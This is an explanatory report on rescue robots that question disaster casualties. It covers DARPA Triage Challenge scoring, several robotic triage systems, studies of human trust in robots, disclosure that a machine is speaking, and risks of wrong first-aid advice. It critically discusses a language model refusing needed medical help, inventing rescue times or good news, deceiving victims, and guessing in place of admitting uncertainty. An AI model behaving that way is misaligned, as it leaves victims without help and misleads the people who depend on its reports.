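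To score robots on this task, DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) for the Triage Challenge define four possible results for verbal alertness:

| Result | What the casualty does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Answers coherently and relevantly after no more than two prompts, and is oriented to time, person and place |
| Abnormal | Gives a confused or irrelevant answer, or makes only sounds or remarks of pain or distress |
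| Absent | Makes no vocal sound after two prompts |
| Not testable | Has an injured mouth, jaw or throat |

The robot also assesses whether the casualty is moving and has their eyes open, again using spoken prompts if necessary. These results largely determine who leaves first. A living casualty who neither speaks nor moves has evacuation priority 1. Someone whose speech and movement are both abnormal has priority 2, and someone fully alert who can't walk has priority 3. Priority 4 covers both people who can walk and the dead.

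By these definitions, the woman under the stairwell would probably be priority 3, because she answers clearly and moves as far as the beam allows. Verbal alertness covers only whether she can hold a sensible exchange, so her remark that her leg has stopped hurting would count as evidence of normal alertness. A robot that assesses alertness therefore also needs to send her words to a medic.

### ARTEMIS

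*ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first systems to combine a walking robot, spoken questions and a triage label. The system, from Purdue University, uses a robot dog that finds a person with its camera, walks up and asks about their main symptoms. A speech recogniser turns the reply into complaints such as "chest pain" or "numbness". A small neural network combines these with the person's age and vital signs, and assigns a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Responders see the level on a web page with the person's photograph and location.

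The researchers report an accuracy of 74% overall and 99% for level 1. Both figures come from records of hospital emergency patients, not from people the robot questioned. Nurses had already noted these patients' complaints and measured their vital signs. The robot didn't measure vital signs, and its outdoor trial was a staged demonstration.

The 99% figure has another weakness. After cleaning, only about 270 of the roughly 268,000 records (0.1%) were from level 1 patients. To balance the levels, the researchers blended the records of similar patients into artificial ones until each level had about 118,000, so more than 99% of the level 1 records were artificial. The network may have learned mainly to recognise blends of a few hundred real people, and Senthilkumaran and colleagues acknowledge that this group may not be representative. On records from another hospital, which contained only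 vital signs, the accuracy for level 1 was 64%.

ARTEMIS is best understood as an early sketch of the whole process. It connected the robot, the conversation and the label, but did not establish whether the label would be correct for an injured person amid the noise of a disaster.

### Listening and looking at the same casualty

A team at the University of Pennsylvania built a fuller version for the DARPA competition. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that finds people from above and several wheeled robots that then go to them. When a robot reaches a casualty, it plays instructions through a loudspeaker and records the reply with a directional microphone. Whisper transcribes the recording, and a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters judges whether the text is coherent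 and whether the casualty mentions an injury.

Other programs examine the same person. One tracks the casualty's joints across three camera frames to detect movement. The vision-language model and two other image programs check for wounds, severe bleeding and closed eyes. A thermal camera measures breathing from the warmth of the air at the nose and mouth, and a radar detects small chest movements. Software combines the results into one report, which appears with a photograph on the map that responders carry.

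In the first year, a larger model analyzed the images at a base station. This took up to 30 seconds per casualty, and robots had to wait for each other. The team then moved everything onto the robots, which ran small models. Long instructions made these models less accurate, so the team used short yes-or-no questions instead, such as "is there a head injury".

For each sign, the team used whichever of three image programs did best on its own test data. Volunteers and manikins with made-up injuries had supplied the images:

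| Sign | Accuracy of the best program |
|---|---|
| Head injury | 83.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 80.6% |
| Torso injury | 74.6% |
| Arm injury | 68.7% |
| Leg injury | 64.2% |
| Severe bleeding | 50.5% |

Severe bleeding can kill within minutes, and the best program was right only about half the time. Hughes and colleagues describe how to build a test of verbal alertness but don't report its accuracy.

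Their experience with heart rates is a warning about combining signs. One of the neural networks they used in the first year tended to give a rate between 72 and 78 beats a minute, whatever the true rate was. Its results often looked reasonable next to the true values, and the fault emerged on closer analysis. A casualty in shock could have had a racing heart and a report showing a normal one. Such a reading is worse than a missing one because it seems to confirm that the person is well.

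In the second year, the team used radar to measure heart rate. The radar worked only when the person kept still, so the robot used its loudspeaker to ask them not to move. If a casualty can't hear or understand the robot, it may therefore be harder to measure their heart rate as well as to question them.

### Filling in the answers a robot didn't get

A robot at a real scene will often miss some signs because smoke hides a wound or the casualty faces away. In April 2026 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University published a method for estimating the missing ones from the rest. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, use a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of what tends to cause or accompany what, with a probability for each link. The network calculates

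P(all signs) = P(sign 1 | its causes) × P(sign 2 | its causes) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". Once the robot has observed some of the signs, software can use this to work out the most probable values of the others.

No suitable data existed to learn the probabilities from, so the researchers estimated them with three emergency medicine experts. When the experts said one thing almost always leads to another, as an amputated leg leads to severe bleeding, the researchers entered a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. For weaker associations, such as between a head injury and confused speech, they entered 0.4 to 0.6.

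They report results from two runs at the competition's first event, with 11 and 9 casualties played by volunteers and manikins. They left out a third run because hardware failed before it began. The robots had to assess nine signs for each of the 20 casualties, 180 in all:

| | Sensors alone | With the Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the system reported, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Signs it got right | 25 | 96 |
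| Share right, of all 180 | 14% | 53% |
| Share right, of those it reported | 46% | 56% |
| Verbal alertness reported, out of 20 | 8 | 19 |
| Verbal alertness right | 3 | 7 |

Most of the improvement from 14% to 53% came from giving more answers, since the answers became only moderately more reliable. Some of the new answers may have been easy. The sensors alone never gave an answer about head injuries, while the network got 15 of 19 right, but a system can do well on head injuries by assuming that most people don't have one.

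The network made almost no difference to how reliably the system assessed verbal alertness. The sensors were right in 3 of 8 attempts (38%), and the full system in 7 of 19 (37%). Random guessing among the four possible results would get at least 7 of 19 right about one time in six. Twenty casualties are too few to establish how good the system is, but these results give no reason to rely on it.

The method can also mislead whoever reads the report. The network can estimate "abnormal" speech from a visible head wound, even if the robot never heard the person speak. A medic who sees "verbal alertness: abnormal" will assume that someone asked a question and got a confused reply. The report should therefore separate what the robot heard from what the network inferred. Rusiecki and colleagues suggest passing the sensors' own confidence to the network in future, which would make a poorly heard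 answer count for less than a clear one.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Triage Challenge from 2023 to 2026 to test how well robots and software can sort casualties in the first minutes of an emergency. The casualties were actors and manikins with simulated injuries, and the actors could answer spoken prompts. The organisers added obstacles such as smoke, darkness, rubble and loud background noise. Ground robots had to stay at least two metres from every casualty. DARPA also banned internet and cloud services during the runs, so speech recognisers and language models had to run on site.

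The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, teams first went through four "gates", each testing one part of the job: finding casualties, sorting them quickly, assessing them in detail and measuring their vital signs. The best teams then worked with human medics on a larger course.

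#### How the scoring treated speech

The third gate, trauma assessment, scored alertness. DARPA calculated

alertness score = right / (right + wrong + missing)

with verbal, eye and movement results counting equally. Alertness made up a third of the gate's score, and injuries and evacuation priority made up the rest. Verbal alertness therefore accounted directly for a ninth, or about 11 points out of 100. It also mattered indirectly, because the correct evacuation priority depends on it.

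The formula scores a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so a team whose robot couldn't hear a casualty lost nothing by guessing and had a fair chance of gaining points. "Not testable" was the right answer only for someone with an injured mouth, jaw or throat, not for someone the robot couldn't hear over the noise. The same incentive teaches language models to guess instead of saying "I don't know". This scoring is a reasonable way to make teams in a competition attempt everything, but in a rescue a guessed "normal" could leave someone waiting who should have gone first, whereas a medic who read "couldn't hear" would know to check.

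To win this gate's prize, a team also had to get the evacuation priority right for at least 60% of casualties. With four priorities, random choice would average 25%, so 60% is well above chance. It is still far too low for unsupervised use, because a system could meet it in a scene with 54 casualties and give 21 people the wrong priority. The benchmark also counts all errors equally, although confusing priorities 3 and 4 is much less serious than recording a dying person as someone who can wait.

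#### No one to correct the machine

DARPA didn't allow team members to help their software make medical judgements. They couldn't mark casualties in an image, take photographs, or confirm or reject a triage category or injury that the system proposed. They also couldn't speak to casualties through the robot, because all audio communication had to be autonomous.

These rules made the competition a clean test of the software, because no doctor could correct its errors remotely. They also banned human relay, perhaps the simplest use of a talking robot. As a result, the competition couldn't show how well a robot and a remote medic would perform together. Operator approval prevented most mission failures in the drone study by Ji and colleagues, and a medic who could listen to a casualty's reply might also catch many errors, though probably fewer when rushed.

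In the later rounds, medics entered the scene ten minutes after the start, carrying phones that showed at least where the casualties were, who was urgent, and who had severe bleeding or trouble breathing. Teams could let their systems use updates from these medics, so a medic beside a casualty could correct the system's information, but nobody could correct it remotely.

#### The tornado

Two teams reached the championship round. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the round as a simulation of the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others lay on the ground or wandered about asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, used drones it had built and three four-legged Spot robots. DARPA lists RoboScout as the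 winner of the $1.5 million grand prize and a team called DART as the runner-up. The University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* says RoboScout also "aced" the first phase in 2024.

The prize went to the team whose machines best helped the medics. The weights were:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Machines locate casualties quickly | 25% |
| Machines sort them quickly and correctly | 25% |
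| Medics reach the severely injured in time | 20% |
| Evacuation priorities are right | 15% |
| The right people get the first places in the evacuation vehicles | 15% |

Teams could earn 15 extra points if their robots ran without remote control for at least 60% of the time.

Teams had to submit a result for verbal alertness, along with movement and a vital sign, before a casualty's evacuation priority could count, but nobody scored whether that result was right. RoboScout's victory is therefore good evidence that robots can find and sort casualties fast enough to be useful to medics, but weak evidence that they can question casualties. DART won the gate that did score alertness, which implies that it met the 60% benchmark for evacuation priority. DARPA's list of winners gives no scores, so it doesn't show how far DART exceeded the benchmark or how often its robots judged a spoken reply correctly.

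### What silence means

If a casualty doesn't answer, the robot has to decide what that means. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the casualties at a site are unresponsive, and that 30% of the alert ones give no reply the robot can recognise, because of noise, deafness or language. Of 100 casualties, 20 are unresponsive and silent. Of the 80 who are alert, 24 also seem silent. The chance that a silent casualty is unresponsive is

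20 / (20 + 24) ≈ 45%

So more than half of the people who seem not to answer are alert.

Asking again helps only if the first attempt failed for a reason that may have passed. A siren may stop before the second prompt, but a deaf person won't hear either prompt. Under the competition's definitions, the tests of speech, eyes and movement can all involve spoken prompts, so a deaf casualty who lies still with closed eyes could fail all three for the same reason. If 30% of alert casualties fail each test, software that treats the failures as independent will calculate that only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would fail all three, and will greatly overestimate the probability that the person is unresponsive.

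Evidence that doesn't depend on hearing is much more useful. Suppose a camera sees deliberate movement, such as a hand wiping away dust, in 80% of alert casualties, and wrongly reports it in 5% of unresponsive ones. If these rates don't depend on whether the person replied, the chances are:

| What the robot has | Chance that the casualty is unresponsive |
|---|---|
| No reply | 45% |
| Three failed prompts, all with the same cause | 45% |
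| Three failed prompts, wrongly treated as independent | 90% |
| No reply, but deliberate movement | 5% |
| No reply and no deliberate movement | 80% |

Misjudging whether a casualty is responsive can lead to deaths. If a robot labels an alert person unresponsive, a medic may go to them first while someone else bleeds. A robot can also label an unconscious person responsive if its speech recogniser outputs an answer the person never gave.

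In the worst case, a robot classifies a living person as dead. Under DARPA's definitions, a casualty who neither speaks nor moves has priority 1 if the robot detects a pulse or breathing. If it detects neither, the casualty counts as deceased and has priority 4. The classification then depends on a radar or thermal camera, which may be pointed through dust at someone half covered by rubble. These sensors can miss breathing, so a robot that can't see a person's chest shouldn't be able to record a death.

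A better procedure would vary the prompts. The robot could ask in another language, ask the person to raise a hand or knock on something, and switch off its motors to listen. It could also measure the noise while it speaks, to estimate whether anyone at that distance could have heard it. If such steps reduced the share of alert casualties who seem silent from 30% to 10%, about 71% of all casualties who seem silent would be unresponsive.

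When a casualty doesn't answer, the robot should report what it tried and observed, without diagnosing the casualty: "No reply to two prompts in English and one in Spanish. Loud generator nearby. Chest moving, face not visible." A medic can draw a conclusion from that or decide to go and look. Reporting only "unresponsive" would leave out the generator noise, which may have kept the casualty from hearing the questions.

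### Children, foreign speakers and frightened people

Questions about time and place are meant for adults. A healthy four-year-old may not know what day it is, and may not speak to a stranger, let alone a machine. Software designed for adult answers could record the child as confused or unresponsive. It could also misinterpret vital signs. DARPA counts more than 35 breaths a minute as a sign of respiratory distress, but many healthy babies breathe faster than that. A robot should estimate whether it is facing a child before it applies any threshold and, if so, quickly have a person speak to the child. In the meantime, the simplest questions, such as "Can you wave at me?", are probably best.

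The robot can make a different mistake with people who don't speak its language. ARTEMIS supported only English, and its developers suggested changing the robot's accent to suit the region, which doesn't help someone who knows no English. If a man answers an English prompt in fluent Turkish, a recogniser set to English may transcribe his words as nonsense, which a language model will then classify as incoherent. The robot would report "abnormal", as it would for a man with a head injury. The system needs a separate result for "spoke, but the robot didn't understand", and it should send that recording to a person who may recognise the language.

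Pictures or written questions would help some foreign speakers and most deaf people. The competition gave teams little chance to try this because DARPA barred the robots from emitting nearly all visible light, which seems to rule out a lit screen. A rescue service has no such restriction and could display a few simple pictures, such as a hand being raised.

Fear, like an injury, can keep a person silent. Someone who has just survived an attack may take a drone for a weapon and lie still until it leaves. Someone else may back away from a robot dog in the dark, or breathe fast because it is approaching, and the sensors could record the fast breathing as a medical sign. The actors in Texas had agreed to take part and knew that robots were coming, so the final couldn't measure how often people react this way. A service could get a first idea from exercises in which some volunteers don't know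 that a robot will reach them first, as long as they have agreed to surprises and can stop at any time.

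## How people respond when a rescue robot speaks to them

A robot may need only a few minutes to question a casualty, but the casualty may then wait beside it for hours. Rescuers take 4 to 10 hours to physically reach a survivor found deep in rubble, according to Murphy's *Emergency Informatics and the Survivor Buddy Project*. During that time the robot may be the person's only link to the outside world. Its words and movements can affect how frightened and lonely the person feels, and whether they follow instructions.

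### Survivor Buddy

According to CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy* (2010), Murphy's group has worked on this problem since 2007 with Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who studied how people respond socially to machines. Their robot head, Survivor Buddy, fits onto an ordinary rescue robot and has a screen, microphones and loudspeakers. A survivor could use it to talk to responders or family by video, watch television or listen to music. Responders could play music with a beat meant to steady the survivor's heart rate or breathing. Choosing what to watch or hear would also give the survivor some control over the situation.

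The idea of offering music came from a mine accident in which trapped miners asked for an MP3 player, according to Live Science's *Behind The Scenes*. Murphy said they had grown tired of talking to responders. Human relay is valuable, but a victim may not want to talk for ten hours.

People in earlier tests called rescue robots "creepy". The robots made no eye contact, spoke in an unchanging tone and came too close. Most were black with bright headlights, so in the dark they blinded people and were almost invisible themselves. Survivor Buddy's designers wanted it to keep eye contact, glow in colour, and move more slowly and speak more softly near people. A robot could also be too far away. Nass imagined one that stood 100 feet from a victim and said it was very concerned about them, which would seem insincere. A language model can easily produce kind sentences, but they may not help much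 if the robot's behaviour contradicts them.

Cindy Bethel and Murphy had already tested whether a robot without a face could calm people. Their 128 participants met robots in a dark, confined, simulated disaster site. *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication* describes how they used body movement, posture, orientation, colour and sound to make two models of rescue robot more expressive. Participants were calmer with the expressive robots. They also judged later robots against the first one they had met. A loud drone that reaches a victim first may therefore affect how the person responds to a quieter robot that arrives later.

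### A human voice or a companion

The voice that the woman under the stairwell hears could be a medic speaking through the robot or the robot speaking for itself. In *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing*, Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues compared these two possibilities in a study of 84 students. On their own computers, the students watched a news report about a deadly tornado, imagined that they were trapped, and interacted with a simulated Survivor Buddy. It played relaxing videos and offered them a choice of others.

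The researchers changed only the robot's wording. In the relay version it said, "I am the controller of the robot that is here to help you." In the messenger version it called itself a robot and passed on advice from "my controller". In the companion version it also called itself a robot, but gave the advice as its own. Some students heard an explanation of the robot's role beforehand and others did not. All of them then rated their experience on ten-point scales:

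| Average rating | Relay | Messenger | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 5.45 | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| Isolation | 6.54 | 7.36 | 7.48 |
| Belief that a human was behind the words, role not explained | 5.57 | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Belief that a human was behind the words, role explained | 6.21 | 6.89 | 3.48 |

The companion frightened people least but left them feeling more alone than the relay did. Groom and colleagues therefore suggest switching between roles, using the relay when rescuers have to coordinate closely with the victim, for example because they fear another collapse, and the companion when the victim may be going into shock. Someone in shock also needs medical attention, so the companion could keep the person calm while a medic listens, but it shouldn't replace the medic.

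The experiment probably underestimates the benefit of human relay. All three versions used the same recorded, artificial voice, so the "controller" was a synthetic voice describing itself as a person. A real medic who answered the woman's questions might reduce her fear much more.

Explaining the robot's role beforehand increased trust. Students who heard the explanation rated their confidence in being rescued at 8.30 on average, compared with 7.42 for the others. They also followed more of the robot's recommendations, 3.57 out of six compared with 3.12. But each recommendation was only about which of two similar videos to watch, and students choosing at random would have followed three on average. The result is weak evidence about whether a victim would keep still or endure pain because a robot told them to.

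### Emotional signals

A robot can also signal with lights when speech or text fails. *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication* reports three online studies of this idea. The researchers recruited 112, 223 and 151 people, and analysed answers from the 78, 133 and 102 who passed checks for attention and consistency.

In the first study, participants chose emotions to match a robot's messages. They mostly matched finding a survivor with excitement or happiness, and a risk of further collapse with fear. In the second, participants rated how good, powerful and active each message seemed, and software found the closest emotion. The results were broadly similar. The third used videos of a wheeled robot whose text messages were almost unreadable. Some participants also saw coloured lights that represented the robot's "emotion", and their accuracy in identifying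 the messages was about nine percentage points higher than that of participants who saw no lights. Accuracy was still below 60% for every message.

The participants in the third study played rescue workers, not victims. They had training in what the lights meant, but 41 of the 102 failed to learn all five patterns. A victim would have no training. The robot signaled "fear" with a dim, slowly pulsing red light. A trained responder might understand it as a warning about a risk of collapse, but it might only alarm a victim lying beside the robot. Such lights should face away from victims or stay off near them.

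### Following a robot that has already failed

Automation bias may affect victims as well as operators. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

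Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller trials of other failures. R&D World reported that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

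The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have realised they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought the experiment required them to follow the robot. Following it also wasn't obviously foolish, since there was smoke in the hallway they had come through.

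A later physical experiment also found that people readily follow robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during what participants thought was a different study. About 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit, but this overall figure doesn't show how many would do so after seeing the robot fail.

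Robots' mistakes matter more in computer simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of virtual mazes twice, with a robot's help if they wanted it. When the robot performed badly, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and people who didn't trust it usually declined its help the second time. But in pilot tests, some participants followed an endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes before they realised it had failed. People can react to a mistake only if they notice it, and the woman under the stairwell has no way to check whether the robot has passed on her location.

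Other people's behaviour also affects whether someone follows a robot, though a victim trapped alone has no crowd to compare it with. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of participants followed a robot that had made no mistakes. The share fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, to 45% if it had made none but a crowd was running the other way, and to below 12% if there was both a mistake and a crowd.

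People with a reason to stay may not obey a rescue robot. In *Nudging or Waiting?*, Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023) gave 20 participants three minutes to leave a simulated burning school and paid them for items they collected on the way. Only 10% got out in time on their first attempt, compared with 85% on their second. A robot that kept leading people towards the exit worked better on the first attempt than one that waited for them to ask. The payments stood in for valuables, and a parent looking for a child would have a much stronger reason to ignore the robot.

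### Whether fluent speech makes trust stronger

A language model can supply a reason for every instruction. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested what reasons do to people's willingness to follow. In an online simulation, a robot led participants on a pointless figure-eight route to a meeting room. When an emergency began, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other, with one of these messages:

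| The robot's message | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| None (from an earlier study) | 12% |
| A request to follow it, with no reason | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each group had only about 60 people, so chance could explain the smaller differences, including the apparent effect of "because I am a robot". The larger differences are more convincing. The last message persuaded significantly more people than a plain request, even though the robot had just made a mistake in front of them. The message was also misleading, because the two exits were equally far away.

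In a second test, saying more didn't help. A long explanation of the emergency and the robot's abilities persuaded 39% of participants, compared with 42% for a short one, and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. The study varied the robot's wording but not its voice, and participants couldn't ask it questions.

Fluent speech probably strengthens trust, mainly because a language model can give a relevant-sounding reason for any instruction, even a wrong one. It can also answer a victim's doubts one by one, which none of these experiments tested. As with its messages about a lost link, the robot should give only reasons that the command post has confirmed or its records support, even if another reason would be more calming.

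Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act with authority, using emergency lights, forceful gestures and commands. That manner suits a robot guiding people along a route that engineers have tested, but it is a poor fit for a language model improvising answers to medical questions, because it could make a victim less willing to question a mistake. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. For example, a robot might tell the woman under the stairwell, "I don't know if you should move your leg. Please wait while I ask a medic."

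### The message on the blanket in Lyman

Military Times (2026) reported that on 25 April 2026 a ground robot caught up with a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the area around Lyman, a front-line town in eastern Ukraine. She had walked for hours, past shell craters and the bodies of neighbours. The robot carried a blanket painted with the words "Grandma, get on!" Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used the robot, with a reconnaissance drone overhead, because Russian drones had made an ordinary evacuation impossible.

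*Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) identifies the woman as Antonina Horuzha. Citing the BBC, Wilkins writes that the remote operators added the message to convince her that the robot was a friend. Horuzha said she had thought she would "lie among the trees and that would be it". She got on, and the robot carried her away.

The same class of robot also carries ammunition, so she could hardly have judged its purpose from its appearance. The written message named a single action, addressed someone like her and suggested that a person was operating the robot. It worked without a microphone, a speech recogniser or a quiet road. Rescue services could similarly put their name and a short instruction on their robots in the main local languages.

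A painted message doesn't prove good intentions, since an enemy could paint the same words. Horuzha was also exhausted and had few alternatives, so she might have climbed on without the message. The case shows that a very simple message can be enough for one person, but not how many others would have hidden or run.

### How far volunteers can stand in for victims

None of the volunteers in these experiments was trapped, seriously injured or in real danger. Groom and colleagues acknowledge that watching a news report couldn't produce anything like a victim's anxiety, and that students in the United States are a narrow group. Murphy told Live Science that well-fed, well-rested people reacted strongly to robots after no more than an hour in a test. She expected pain, fear and disorientation to make those reactions stronger.

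Stronger reactions in a real emergency could raise or lower people's trust in a robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people who feel in danger may trust a robot more because they hand it responsibility for the decision. This could explain why volunteers followed a faulty robot through a smoky building but not through a virtual maze. But fear can also make people flee or freeze. Wagner warns that researchers can't assume laboratory findings will hold in a real emergency. He says his group has had mixed results when trying to confirm its simulations with physical robots.

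Virtual reality may narrow part of the gap between experiments and real emergencies. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical fire-alarm experiment with people wearing virtual-reality equipment. Their choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched the physical results. This makes virtual reality useful for testing new designs cheaply, but the physical experiment was also safe, so the match doesn't show what people would do in an actual fire.

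The tasks also differ. Most of the trust experiments measured whether someone would follow a robot for a few minutes, but the woman under the stairwell can't walk. Rescuers need her to answer questions, conserve her strength and keep her leg still, possibly for ten hours. Nobody in these studies had to rely on a robot for that long, so a figure such as 95% is a poor basis for predicting what she would do. The comparisons between groups are somewhat more useful. If a clear explanation helps a relaxed student, it is worth trying with a frightened person, though it might have to be shorter.

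A more realistic test would put volunteers in a mock collapse for several hours, with medics watching. Researchers could also interview people like Horuzha about what they thought when the robot approached.

### Telling a victim that no human is speaking

Victims may not work out for themselves whether a person is speaking. In the experiment by Groom and colleagues, students who heard no explanation were about equally likely to believe that a human was behind the words in all three versions, regardless of whether the voice called itself "the controller" or "a robot". Beliefs differed between the versions only when students heard a clear explanation beforehand. Synthetic voices now sound much more human than the one in that experiment, so a frightened person today would probably find it even harder to tell.

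The main psychological argument against telling victims that a computer is speaking is that they might find the voice less comforting. Students felt less alone with the relay version, and a victim who learns this might feel abandoned, stop answering or ignore good advice. These concerns are reasonable, but none of the experiments compared victims who knew that no human was speaking with victims who wrongly believed that one was.

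The existing evidence mildly favours disclosure. Explaining the robot's role raised confidence and compliance on average across the three versions. It also raised the intelligence rating of the companion, the version that frightened people least, from 5.9 to 7.1. However, the companion's explanation also mentioned a human controller whose suggestions informed the robot, and people may have found it reassuring to know that rescuers were involved. A good disclosure should therefore tell the victim what both the humans and the machine are doing.

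Hiding the truth also creates a risk later. If the woman discovers after six hours that the "medic" was software, she may doubt everything it told her, including that help is coming. By then, rescuers may need her cooperation more than they did at first.

Telling people that a machine is speaking won't prevent them from trusting it too much. The volunteers who followed the faulty robot in Georgia knew it was a robot. In an experiment Nass ran in 1993, graduate students in a technical field rated a computer's performance more kindly when they gave their feedback on that computer than when they gave it on another one, though they insisted that they would never do such a thing. The woman can probably still take comfort from a voice she knows is a machine's, but knowing this won't reliably stop her from acting on bad advice.

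Withholding information is also different from lying. Wagner notes that first responders may avoid telling an evacuee that a relative has died, and he thinks a robot might acceptably do the same. But he considers the general use of deception to gain compliance probably unethical. If the woman asks whether her husband is alive, the model could say it will ask a rescuer to talk to her about him, but it shouldn't invent good news. If she asks whether she is talking to a person, it should tell her at once that she isn't.

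Whatever the law requires, it is psychologically better for the robot to start with a short disclosure: "I am a robot from the fire service. A computer is choosing my words." If it is true, the robot should add, "A medic is listening and can speak to you." It may need to repeat this to someone who is confused or drifting in and out of consciousness. When the medic takes over, they should give their name and say that they are a person. The robot should say when the medic leaves the conversation or the link drops.

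## Wrong and overconfident answers to victims

If the woman under the stairwell asks a question after the medic has left the conversation, the language model can answer it, decline or pass it on. Several people might catch a wrong report to the operator before anyone acts on it, but nobody checks the model's answer before the victim hears it, and people in an emergency readily follow a robot. The harm from an error depends mostly on what it makes the victim do.

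### What a wrong answer makes someone do

A wrong answer can make victims move when they should stay, or stay when they should leave. A robot might tell someone to pull a trapped leg free, or to leave by the nearest exit when the corridor outside has filled with gas. "Stay where you are and wait for rescuers" is good advice for most people in a collapsed building, but not for someone in a basement where the water is rising.

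These sentences are ordinary safety advice, so a filter that looks for dangerous phrases would let them through. Whether they are right depends on where the fire, the water and the open routes are, information the model can get only from the robots, the command post or the victim. Wrong advice to stay is also hard to discover afterwards, because if someone follows it and dies, investigators may conclude that the rescuers came too late.

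Harmful first aid can be an action or an omission. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) lists twelve errors, any one of which ruins an otherwise good answer. They include pulling an object out of a wound, giving water to an unconscious person, removing a tourniquet (a tight band that stops bleeding from a limb) before the casualty reaches hospital, and continuing to press on a bleeding limb after pressure has clearly failed.

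A wrong answer can also make a victim stop calling for help. If the model tells the woman that rescuers know where she is and she should save her strength, she may stop banging on a pipe. If her location never reached the command post, a crew listening for survivors could then pass over her.

A language model can also easily produce a false rescue time, such as "Someone will be with you in 20 minutes," without any information to support it. The woman might be comforted and drink the last of her water or use up her phone battery. When nobody comes, she may stop believing the voice or try to free herself. Freeing a trapped person often takes many hours, so any estimate should come from the command post.

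News about relatives needs even more care. A model could match a name or a flat number to the wrong person. A mother wrongly told that her son is safe may not tell rescuers which room he was sleeping in, and one told that he is dead may start digging towards him. Even correct news of a death could be too much for someone to bear alone in the dark. A person should confirm who has died and then deliver the news.

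Needless refusals can be just as dangerous. If a rescue robot tells a victim "I can't give medical advice, please contact the emergency services", the reply is useless because the emergency services sent the robot. Rules for how models should behave can encourage such replies. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a rule requiring an assistant to avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if improper, and to admit its lack of expertise. All the judges in the study found that some replies broke this rule by giving detailed instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) without enough of a disclaimer, but a person helping someone whose heart has stopped needs those details.

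### The crushed leg

The advice to free herself if she can is generally sensible but wrong for this woman, whose leg is pinned under a beam. Muscle under a heavy weight loses its blood supply and begins to break down. While the beam presses on her leg, much of what leaks from the damaged muscle stays there. When the beam comes off, blood flows through the leg again and carries away potassium, which can stop her heart, and muscle protein, which can make her kidneys fail. Rescuers therefore want a medic beside her, with fluids and drugs ready, before they lift the beam.

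Being freed may put her in new danger, and if her leg has stopped hurting, it may have lost its blood supply or nerve function. Generic advice misses both risks because it presents release as the end of the danger and less pain as good news. To advise her properly, the model would have to ask how long the beam has been there and whether she faces a more urgent threat.

The answers can reverse the advice. Someone whose foot has been under a fallen shelf for a minute should usually get free at once. If the woman has been under a beam for two hours in a space that seems stable, she should keep her leg still and wait for a medic. If fire then reached the stairwell, she should try to get out anyway, because the fire would be more dangerous than freeing her leg.

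First-aid guidance also differs on when to remove a weight that is pinning a victim. Under some guidelines, bystanders should remove it as soon as they safely can, however long it has been there, while under others they should leave it in place after about 15 minutes. A model trained on both might give either answer, so the service's doctors need to choose a rule before a disaster.

A strong model would probably explain crush syndrome correctly if someone asked about it by name. But the woman asks only whether she should pull her leg out, and she has no reason to mention how long it has been trapped.

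### How good first-aid advice from language models is

The studies closest to this problem were done with written questions, on a phone and in a hospital. None had a robot advise a real disaster victim, and such a test may not exist.

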